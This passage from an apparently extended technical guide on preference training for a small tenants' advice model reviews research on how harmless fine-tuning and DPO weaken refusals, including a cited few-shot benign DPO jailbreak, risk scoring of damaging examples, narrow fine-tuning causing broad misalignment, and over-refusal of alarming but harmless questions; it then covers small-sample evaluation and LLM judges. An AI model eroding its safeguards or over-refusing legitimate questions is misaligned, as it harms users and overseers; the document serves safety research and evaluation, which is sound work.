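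Medical models from other developers also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. In its tests, UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Some medical training evidently preserves or improves safety, but a developer can't assume that it will.

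### Losses after preference training

The best evidence on ordinary preference data comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They used SFT to teach billion-parameter models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset that mostly rewards helpfulness.

The models differed only in the last part of their pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). One finished with ordinary web pages, and another with text that described harmful scenarios and criticised unsafe answers. These two refused about equally often before DPO. The table shows how many percentage points their refusal rates fell after DPO.

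| Test list | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Both models lost a large share of their refusals, although the training did not target safety. Lu and colleagues found a similar effect with a much narrower task. They used reinforcement learning to teach two models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. The models learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the model whose pretraining ended with web text and by 6.1 points in the one whose pretraining ended with safety text.

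The order of the pretraining text also mattered. The average loss after DPO was 20.9 points when the safety text came after a batch of web text, and 35.9 when it came before. But ending with safety text helped less as the rest of pretraining grew. It reduced the loss by 9.1 points for a model that had seen about 50 billion tokens, and by only 0.5 for one that had seen 4 trillion. Most models that a small team would download have had long pretraining, so their makers could not have relied on a small amount of safety text at the end.

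It is hard to say how much DPO would weaken the tenants' adviser's refusals, because Lu and colleagues used 240 times as many training pairs as the developer has, and their main models were small and trained on little text. A lower learning rate also weakened refusals less. A short run on 250 pairs at a low learning rate may therefore do little damage, but using so few pairs does not guarantee this. In an experiment designed as an attack, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that a handful of harmless preference pairs weakened models' refusals.

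### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a risk score to every example in two public instruction datasets. The score estimates whether training on an example moves the weights more towards those of an unsafe model or those of a model with extra safety training. They used LoRA to fine-tune separate models on groups of 1,000 examples with different scores. The table shows harmful compliance after training on Dolly, one of the two datasets.

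| Model | Highest-risk group | Middle group | Lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 71.3% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.8% | 37.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.3% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

All these groups were the same size, so the number of examples alone is little help in judging the danger. A developer also can't reliably find the risky examples by looking for harmful content, because they contain none. Wang and colleagues also ranked the examples with a reward model that judges safety. For Qwen3 on Dolly, the group ranked riskiest did the most damage, but the other groups were ranked in the wrong order.

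Calculating the risk scores requires two comparison models, one of them deliberately unsafe, which is more than most small projects can justify. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted the damage to a 32-billion-parameter version. Someone could therefore score a public dataset once and reuse the scores for several models, but this wouldn't help with the tenants' own pairs.

Choosing safer training examples doesn't always prevent the loss of safety behaviour. Guo and colleagues used two methods to find 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. They updated all of Llama 3.1's weights on these examples, with and without extra refusals, and compared the results with training on random examples. The low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but harmful compliance exceeded 52% in all six.

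Training strength probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights of Qwen3 at a tenth of their usual learning rate, even the highest-risk group of examples led to only 10.7% harmful compliance, compared with 2.6% for the lowest-risk group. Guo and colleagues trained much more strongly and found no safe selection of examples.

### Why are refusals so easy to lose?

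Researchers have proposed several explanations, each only partly supported by the evidence. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and helps after opening with "Sure". Training on helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, perhaps even for harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues tested the role of an answer's opening words by starting each answer with a refusal phrase, without retraining the model. After SFT on 100 Alpaca examples, this reduced harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000. Both models could evidently still refuse, but often didn't start a refusal on their own. The opening words can't be the whole explanation, though, since the first model still complied with about a third of the harmful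 requests when its answer began with a refusal phrase.

They also examined what the model was inclined to say at each of its layers, the successive steps in which it computes the next word. After fine-tuning, the tendency to refuse still grew from layer to layer, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger. Replacing the final layer's output with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the damage occurred in the final layer, because the model computes its next word directly from that layer's output, so replacing it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

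Another explanation is that domain training and safety training rely on overlapping directions in the weights. Paramkusham cites research by Ponkshe and colleagues, who could not cleanly separate the directions that matter for safety from those that matter for general ability. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap during training as

$$p_t = \frac{(\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot V}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

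Here $\theta_0$ denotes the initial weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates, and $V$ the change in the weights from training the same model on unsafe answers. A positive $p_t$ means that harmless training has moved the weights partly in the same direction as harmful training.

Training Qwen3 on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples raised $p_t$ throughout. The weights hardly moved along the direction of extra safety training, so the loss of safety wasn't simply a reversal of that training. Safety also didn't decline in proportion to $p_t$. The average safety score of the answers fell from about 5 to 4 while $p_t$ rose from 0 to 6, then dropped below 1 even though $p_t$ was rising more slowly.

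The model seems to tolerate a certain amount of change and then get much worse. This would help explain why LoRA and low learning rates often protect small projects. It also means a developer who sees no loss of safety after one pass can't assume the next will be harmless too. In the same study, larger datasets did more damage. The final safety score was 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, but −0.3 after 50,000. The DPO-aligned Llama, by contrast, had already lost most of its refusals after 100 examples.

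Guo and colleagues suggest that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, mainly in the last layers. They measured sensitivity with the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. If $\lambda$ is the sensitivity along one direction, a small movement of size $\alpha$ changes the model's distribution over answers by a KL divergence of about

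$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$$

The same movement therefore does ten times as much damage when $\lambda$ is ten times as large. After SFT on 100 examples, sensitivity in part of the final layer had grown by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for answers to science questions. However, the sensitivity for refusals was estimated from their gradients, and gradients tend to be larger for less likely text. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused some of the increase, rather than resulted from it.

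The simplest explanation is that domain datasets contain no examples of refusal. A dataset of tenants' questions contains no requests the model should decline, so nothing in training rewards it for continuing to refuse. DPO doesn't correct for this, because its loss uses only the answers in the pairs. The arithmetic experiment fits this explanation, since the reward measured only whether the numbers were correct.

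Without refusals in the training data, nothing protects the model's safety behaviour, but how much it loses depends on the training method, the learning rate and the examples. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the same 100 Alpaca examples, which contained no refusals, using two methods. Harmful compliance was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% when they updated all the weights.

### Other behaviour can change too

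A narrow dataset can affect more than refusals. Paramkusham cites work by Betley and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, in which a model misbehaves well outside the topic of its training. The experiments on harmless data mostly measure answers to harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model trained to advise tenants would start to misbehave without being asked to.

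Paramkusham used the TruthfulQA benchmark to test whether domain training made models more likely to favour common falsehoods. Gemma-2's score fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after healthcare or finance training, but by no more than 1.6 after legal training. Llama 3.2's score fell by about 2 points after healthcare training and rose by about 2 after legal or finance training. Domain training can therefore make a model less accurate outside its domain even when the answers it learned from were correct, but this doesn't always happen.

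DPO can also weaken skills unrelated to safety. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, used SFT to teach a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to complete descriptions of everyday events or solve mathematics problems, then ran DPO for one pass on HH-RLHF.

| Skill taught by SFT | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
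| Completing descriptions (HellaSwag) | 84.1% | 80.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.8% | 58.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.0% | 12.9% |

DPO doesn't always have this effect. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen answers before DPO on the pairs. The average score on a broad set of tests rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, and HellaSwag rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. DPO on the same dataset lowered HellaSwag in the other experiment, where it seems to have damaged the ability that SFT had just added, much as it removed newly learned refusals in Lu and colleagues' models.

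The proposed remedy, maximum preference optimisation (MPO), continues training on the earlier examples during preference training. It adds an SFT term to the loss, like the one used against likelihood displacement, but applies it to old examples instead of the chosen answers. With MPO, accuracy rose to 86.1% on HellaSwag and 67.1% on GSM8K, and fell only to 16.0% on MATH. MPO also uses a different preference loss from DPO, so the old data may not be the only reason for these results.

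The tenants' developer could use the same approach to preserve refusals if they had some of the model's original safety data. Few model makers publish that data, so the developer will usually have to find or write replacements.

### Mixing in safety examples

A common protection is to mix harmful requests paired with safe answers into the training data. Zhang and colleagues added one such example for every 100 task examples, drawing on two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. They selected the examples either at random or with DataRx, which checks the model's internals for signs of refusal and prioritises requests where the model's own answer falls furthest short of the safe one. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over the seven tasks.

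| Added safety data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random BeaverTails examples made the models much less safe than adding no safety data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Random Aegis examples usually improved safety, but not always. After medical training, Qwen2.5's harmful compliance was 17.5% without safety data and 27.1% with random Aegis examples. Choosing the longest safe answers was dangerous with either dataset and raised Llama 3's average harmful compliance above 50%. Long, cautious answers may do little to teach a model to decline.

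Adding safety data generally changed accuracy on the domain task by no more than about 2%. On the medical questions, Llama 3 scored 62.4% without safety data, 62.7% with random Aegis examples and 61.4% with selected ones. However, models that gave fewer harmful answers generally also refused more harmless questions. A model that advises tenants and has this problem might refuse to explain how to break a lease, or how to get into a flat after losing the keys.

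At one safety example per hundred, the tenants' developer would add only two or three. Zhang and colleagues added about 92 to their medical questions, so their results don't show whether two or three would be enough. Which requests the examples cover also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried training on refusals to two kinds of request: those the model already refused and those it had answered unsafely. The second kind led to lower harmful compliance in all three models, even though every safe answer was the same short refusal.

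The developer could also add refusals as preference pairs. The two answers in each pair must differ clearly, because training on pairs of similar refusals can make a model refuse less. The wording of the chosen refusal also matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of making safety pairs for DPO. Refusals written by people were unnatural for the model, which then refused too often and forgot other things it had learned. When the model produced its own refusals under special instructions, it learned to refuse unsafe requests without these problems. The complete dataset had more than 100,000 pairs, so this is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be with a few dozen.

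*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also favours answers close to what the model would naturally write. It argues that unnatural refusals teach the model shortcuts, so it describes choosing answers that are both safe and helpful over short refusals. The evidence from SFT is less clear. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 restate safety answers in its own words before training. This cut harmful compliance from 59.2% to 21.5% with BeaverTails but raised it from 7.5% to 12.2% with Aegis. Restating the answers may help mainly when the originals are poor.

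Safety examples from the developer's own domain may work better than general ones. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) tests a method that gives training examples different weights. Safety got much worse when a general safety dataset replaced the safe examples from the task. That dataset was again BeaverTails, so its quality may explain the result. With task examples, the method also improved safety in a legal setting, with little loss of usefulness.

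### Safety replay, merging and DPO

Paramkusham compared three ways of protecting models during domain training. All three used HH-RLHF, which contains both helpful conversations and refusals.

- Safety replay mixed up to 5,000 chosen answers from HH-RLHF into the domain data and trained a new LoRA adapter on the mixture.
- Merging trained a separate safety adapter on 10,000 chosen answers, and then added half of its weight changes to those of the domain adapter.
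- Safety DPO trained the domain-adapted model for one pass on 5,000 preference pairs.

The table shows how the results differed from domain training alone, in percentage points, for Gemma-2 and Llama 3.2. Each average covers all three domains and includes runs on deliberately altered training data.

| Method | Average change in harmful compliance | Largest increase | Average change in TruthfulQA |
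|---|---|---|---|
| Safety replay | +9.6 | +44.7 | −0.5 |
| Merging | +1.3 | +5.8 | −1.9 |
| Safety DPO | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.2 |

None of the methods made these two models safer on average. Safety replay did the most harm, and its results varied widely between repeated runs. The likely reason is that most of HH-RLHF's chosen answers are helpful replies rather than refusals, so they can teach a model to comply. The safety adapter alone raised Gemma-2's harmful compliance from 1.5% to 24.5%.

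The largest increase from safety replay was in healthcare. Both healthcare runs used the same 9,502 domain examples, so extra domain data can't explain it. But the replay run also had nearly three times as many updates, which may have contributed.

Merging came closer to preserving refusals, but it lowered Gemma-2's TruthfulQA score by a further 3.8 points on average. This fits the idea that safety and general ability depend on overlapping directions in the weights. Merging helped in one domain, cutting Llama 3.2's harmful compliance after legal training by 4 to 5 points. A safety adapter trained on actual refusals might do better, but Paramkusham didn't test one.

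The model learned almost nothing from the preference pairs in safety DPO, so the near-zero result doesn't show that DPO preserves safety. The loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout training, and the model picked the chosen answer only 51.5% of the time. The learning rate was low, and the pairs came from the whole dataset instead of the part about harmful requests.

### Gentler training and later repair

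LoRA and a lower learning rate are the easiest protections for a small team, but they may also limit how much the model learns about the domain. The evidence for LoRA comes from SFT, so it may not apply to DPO. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests a method for preserving the model's internal representation of refusals. In three harmless domains, including medical questions, standard LoRA performed slightly better on the task than this method but lost substantially more refusals. Preserving refusals may therefore mean accepting slightly lower domain performance.

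Safety text at the end of pretraining also had drawbacks in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The model trained this way refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability, even before DPO. Another program's ratings of how harmful the answers were showed at most a weak difference between this model and the one that had finished on web text, so keeping more refusals doesn't necessarily mean giving fewer harmful answers.

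A developer can also try to restore refusals after domain training. Guo and colleagues reduced harmful compliance to 0% using 10 safety examples after SFT on 100 Alpaca examples, and using 50 safety examples after SFT on 5,000. General ability usually changed little, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions. The repair takes few enough examples to be practical for almost any project, but a model that refuses too much could also have a harmful compliance rate of 0%. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests wouldn't reveal excessive refusals, so the developer would need to try harmless questions that sound alarming.

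## Can the developer tell whether the training worked?

After training, the tenants' developer tests the model on the 50 held-out pairs, and the margin favours the chosen answer on 35 of them. The model has almost certainly learned something, because guessing would do this well only about once in 300 tries. It is much harder to tell how much the model has learned, whether a run with other settings was better, or whether the answers it writes have improved.

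### What 50 test pairs can show

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of pairs the model got right and $n$ is the number of pairs. For 35 out of 50, the estimate is 70% and the interval runs from 57% to 83%. The model could be only a little better than guessing, or it could be right on more than four pairs in five.

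This formula understates uncertainty on small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. For 35 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 56% to 81%, close to the textbook interval. But when a model gets every question right, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

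Safety tests often find no failures. Suppose the model refuses all 50 harmful requests on a list. A model that complied with 6% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 50 ($0.94^{50} = 0.045$), so the developer can't rule out a failure rate near 6%. With no failures in $n$ requests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the developer would need about 300 requests without a failure.

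Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. If each model has its own random sample of pairs, the number needed in each sample is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true accuracies. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True accuracies | Pairs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
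| 60% and 85% | About 50 |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 |

With 50 pairs in each sample, the developer would detect a real difference between 60% and 70% less than one time in five.

Testing both models on the same pairs helps, because some pairs are hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" gain in precision. If the two models differ on only a fifth of the pairs, about 155 shared pairs are enough to tell 60% from 70%, but 50 are still too few. Suppose the new model gets 35 of 50 right and the old one gets 30, with eight pairs only the new model gets right and three only the old one does. If the models were equally good, the 11 pairs they differ on would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time.

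Trying many settings makes the problem worse. If 16 runs all had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores varied independently, the best would typically score about 80% on 50 pairs. Scores on the same pairs vary together, so the best score is inflated by less than this, but it is still too high. The developer can use the 50 held-out pairs to choose the settings, but then needs different questions to measure the result. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates sample sizes and corrects for multiple comparisons.

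### Ranking answers and writing them

A larger test set would give a more precise score, but the score would still measure how the model ranks two existing texts, not how well it writes the texts that tenants will read.

A model can have high reward accuracy and still give many rejected answers a higher probability than the chosen ones. Reward accuracy, which training software usually reports, is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy is a stricter measure: the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that well-known models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets after preference training. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. At the point of lowest held-out loss, it had corrected fewer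 than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

They also derived how low a pair's loss must fall before the model ranks the two answers correctly. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one by $c$, the loss must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the landlord example $c$ is 110, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss must fall below 0.00002. Much of the difference in log-probability comes from the chosen answer's length, so a wrong ranking here doesn't mean that the model prefers bad advice.

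Neither measure reliably tracks the quality of the model's answers. In the same experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the model moved farther from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. A developer who watched only the results on held-out pairs would have kept training while the answers got worse.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on a fixed set of pairs with training on answers that the model writes as it learns. Both methods used the IPO loss, with a larger model as the judge. The models trained on fixed pairs picked the preferred answer 60% to 70% of the time. The models trained on their own answers picked it less than half the time but wrote better answers. Among the models trained on fixed pairs,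 accuracy in picking the preferred answer had little relation to win rate. The experiments measured accuracy on the training pairs and used models with 770 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over.

The customer-service experiment in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* is closer to the tenants' project, because it used only 161 pairs and a current 9-billion-parameter model. The table shows three of its 16 DPO runs. A negative reward for the chosen answers means that training made them less likely.

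| Outcome in use | Reward accuracy | Average margin | Reward for chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved in three of four domains | 0.93 | 2.83 | +0.03 |
| Overfitted, with banking near zero | 0.91 | 3.93 | −0.28 |
| Lost earlier skills in two domains | 0.94 | 5.05 | −1.16 |

The most accurate of these models also had the widest margin, yet it was badly damaged. The sign of the chosen answers' reward was a better guide, but it isn't dependable either. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, training on the filtered pairs improved the model even though the chosen answers became less likely.

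Research on separate reward models has found something similar. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. This is partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though a mistake about a common kind of answer can spoil the training and one about text that the language model would almost never write does little harm.

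In *RewardBench 2* (2025), however, accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models picked the best of several answers that a language model had already written. That task is also a form of ranking, so the result is consistent with the others. It suggests that held-out accuracy would be a reasonable measure if the tenants' developer wanted a model to choose between drafts.

The gap between choosing and writing persists in newer models. *PairPref* (2026) reports such a gap in a test of whether models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, used a user's stored preferences only where appropriate.

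### Test pairs that resemble the training pairs

The score of 35 out of 50 may also overstate how well the model ranks responses, because the developer wrote the test pairs with the same habits as the training pairs. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that the score could drop if someone else wrote the questions.

Near-duplicate prompts also inflate the score. With five pairs on each topic, the developer may well have asked twice whether a text message counts as notice. If they pick the 50 test pairs at random from the 300, and a test question has one near-copy, there is an 84% chance that the copy is in the training set. Suppose 15 of the 50 test pairs have a near-copy in the training set, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest. It will score about 70%, although its accuracy on new questions is 60%.

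The remedy for near-duplicates is to hold out whole topics. The customer-service project did something similar, allowing at most five pairs per task and keeping all the pairs from one task on the same side of the split. The developer of the tenants' adviser would test on all five pairs from each of ten topics. The developer should still look for near-duplicates under different topics, since a question about viewings could appear under both landlords' visits and sales.

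Splitting by topic makes the test result less precise. A model that gets one of five deposit questions right is more likely to get the other four right, so five pairs on one topic carry less information than five on separate topics. If results within a topic have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 pairs carry only as much information as about 23 independent ones, and the interval around 70% widens to roughly 51% to 89%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails on small tests and recommend a Bayesian model instead.

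The author's style remains on both sides of the split, however the pairs are divided. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the researchers kept all the answers to a prompt on the same side, and the formatting classifier still succeeded. Only questions and judgements from other people can show whether the tenants' model has learned more than the author's habits.

### The same training, different safety scores

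Safety tests have a further source of error, because the same training can produce models with noticeably different scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (June 2025). They used LoRA to run SFT on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with 14,624 harmless examples from versions of either Dolly or Alpaca that leave out safety-related questions. Each run made five passes over the data, and they repeated it with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then gave every trained model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and used another model to judge whether each response complied.

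Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance with harmful requests in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models that a developer would regard as the same.

Fraser and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. At zero, the model always takes the most likely word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmful compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single Llama model could have found the opposite. Even the same model gave different scores when the researchers repeated the test at 0.7, and the fine-tuned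 models varied more than the originals. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama refused and criticised the user on one attempt, but wrote racist abuse on another.

The content of the answers affected safety more than the training itself did. When Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance with harmful requests rose far less than when it trained on the datasets' answers. GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's online service, presumably because OpenAI adds its own protections. A developer who uses a hosted service can't assume that results from downloadable models apply.

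These experiments used SFT and nearly 60 times as many examples as the tenants' developer has, so results from DPO on 250 pairs may vary either more or less. The sonnet experiment showed that when the dataset is small, changing the seed can also affect results as much as the whole gain from DPO. One safety test before training and one after can't separate the effect of the pairs from chance.

### Using a language model as judge

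A language model can compare hundreds of answers in minutes, so a developer may want to use one in place of an expert. In recent studies, strong models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with three experts who scored 72 research ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used five experts and ten pairs of research reports, and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) asked legal experts how satisfied the parties to a mediation would be. The studies used different measures, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

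| What they judged | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Research reports | Same verdict | 68% | 58% |
| Satisfaction with a mediation | Cohen's kappa | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.34 |

Matching the experts is a modest achievement when they agree so little with each other. The figures are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 54% to 80% around the 68%. A small team that checked a judge on a small number of pairs could expect an interval about as wide.

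Averages can also hide a judge's weakness on the points that matter most. In *InsightPro*, the judge matched the experts on every quality except soundness. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between a language model's scores and a patent attorney's, but only 0.10 on the strength of the legal claims. Similarly, a judge scoring a tenants' adviser could recognise clear, polite advice but miss a wrong notice period.

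Judges are more accurate when they are given the correct answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave its judge official answers to questions about statutes, and the judge agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted. The judge therefore put accuracy at about 62%, while the human raters put it at 72%. An error like this matters less when comparing two models than when reporting one model's accuracy, provided that the judge is equally strict with both.

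In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. A review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), concluded that LLM judges should complement experts rather than replace them.

Language models also share biases and can favour longer answers, certain formats, text that resembles their own, or whichever answer comes first. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for the last bias, but adding judges doesn't correct for the others. *LLMAdBench* (2026) warns that extra judges don't necessarily add independent measurements. In that study, a vote among eight judges was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*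 (2026), 26 language models and three examiners marked Thai bar exam answers. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, and 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's. Agreement among many judges can therefore hide a real disagreement between experts.

An automatic judge becomes less trustworthy once a developer starts choosing models by its scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning in which one model scored highly with such a judge while 94% of its answers opened with the same line, which a person would have noticed after reading 20 of them.

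For the tenants' project, a strong judge is useful for discarding bad runs and finding answers that need a closer look. A small model on the developer's own computer is a weaker choice. In *InsightPro*, agreement with the experts fell to 0.43 for a judge with 27 billion parameters. Before relying on any judge, the developer should compare its verdicts with a housing adviser's on the same answers, and count legal errors separately from style problems.

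### A test for the tenants' adviser

The developer could start by asking a tenants' organisation for 100 recent questions, with personal details removed, and setting them aside until training is finished. These questions would reflect what tenants ask rather than what the developer thought of. The developer should remove any that closely match a training prompt.

Next, the developer trains the model with five seeds, using the settings already chosen on the held-out pairs, and decides in advance which of the five to release. The original model and the release candidate answer all 100 questions, with the same instructions and temperature that will be used for tenants. If the developer uses an SFT stage, answers from the SFT model would also show whether the preference pairs added anything beyond SFT.

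A second housing adviser, who had no part in writing the pairs, then compares the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The order should be random for each question. The adviser first picks the answer they would rather a tenant received, and then checks both for legal errors. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to evaluate answers about leases, offers four criteria for this:

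- whether the answer addresses the legal issue that the tenant raised;
- whether it uses the right jurisdiction and type of tenancy;
- whether it states and applies the rule correctly;
- whether it recognises exceptions or missing facts that could change the advice.

The separate check matters because an answer can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. It would also show whether the trained model's answers are preferred for their tone even though they contain more mistakes.

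If the adviser prefers the trained model on 65 of the 100 questions, the Wilson interval is 55% to 74%, which is good evidence of an improvement by that adviser's standards. With 60 wins, the interval is 50% to 69%, which is too close to an even split to be clear evidence. The developer should also look at the questions where the shorter answer won. If the trained model wins only when it writes more, it may have learned little except to write longer answers. A third adviser could judge 30 of the questions again to show how much the result depends on one person.

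The automatic tests should cover the original model and all five trained models. They should include at least 300 harmful requests, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, and a general exam such as MMLU. Each model should answer the requests several times at the sampling temperature that tenants will get. If harmful compliance is 5% before training and 4% to 7% across the five seeds afterward, the test shows no clear change. If it is above 10% for all five seeds, the preference pairs or the training settings probably caused the increase.

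To test legal knowledge, the developer could add Housing Statutes QA, a set of questions about eviction law in US states from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025). One question is whether the law explicitly regulates landlords of floating homes. A lower score after training would suggest that the model had lost legal knowledge, but a steady score wouldn't show that it gives good advice. Because the questions cover US law, they are of little use for testing a model meant for tenants in Leeds.

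## How should a small team spend its labelling effort?

At ten minutes each, the tenants' 300 pairs take 50 hours to write. The developer could spend some of those hours on a wider range of questions, more answers to each question, a second person's judgements, or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). They could also write fewer pairs, or none.

Writing only good answers is a serious alternative to collecting preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided fixed annotation budgets between SFT and preference training on four tasks, using models of several sizes. Below 1,000 annotated examples, spending the whole budget on SFT gave the best results. With larger budgets, a mixture did better, often with a growing share for preference pairs. The experiments started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions and so had more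 to gain from SFT than the tenants' model would. Still, the developer should run SFT on the 250 chosen answers and test the result before assuming that the rejected answers add anything.

### Questions, answers, verdicts and criteria

With 300 verdicts, the developer can judge one pair of answers to each of 300 questions, or all six pairs among four answers to each of 50 questions. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) gives a reason for each choice. A wide range of prompts may help a model deal with new ones, while several answers to one prompt can teach finer distinctions.

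It is unclear whether a few hundred verdicts are better spent on more questions or on more pairs per question. Feng and Yang got no gain from five pairs per sonnet, but their rejected answers were all similar attempts by one small model. For the tenants' adviser, the stronger argument for more questions is coverage. With only 50 questions, at least 10 of the 60 topics would have no pairs.

A developer can benefit from extra answers without judging them all. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) selected a small subset of candidate answers for quality and diversity, and collected preferences only on that subset. DPO on these preferences beat standard DPO with the same annotation budget.

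The value of a second annotator depends on how long it takes to judge a pair compared with writing one. If judging takes one minute and writing takes ten, judging all 300 pairs a second time takes as long as writing 30 new ones. The table compares these two options using the earlier formula, in which $n$ pairs with a share ε of randomly reversed labels are worth about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones.

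| Dataset | Extra time | Worth in clean pairs, 20% wrong | Worth in clean pairs, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs, one verdict each | None | 108 | 243 |
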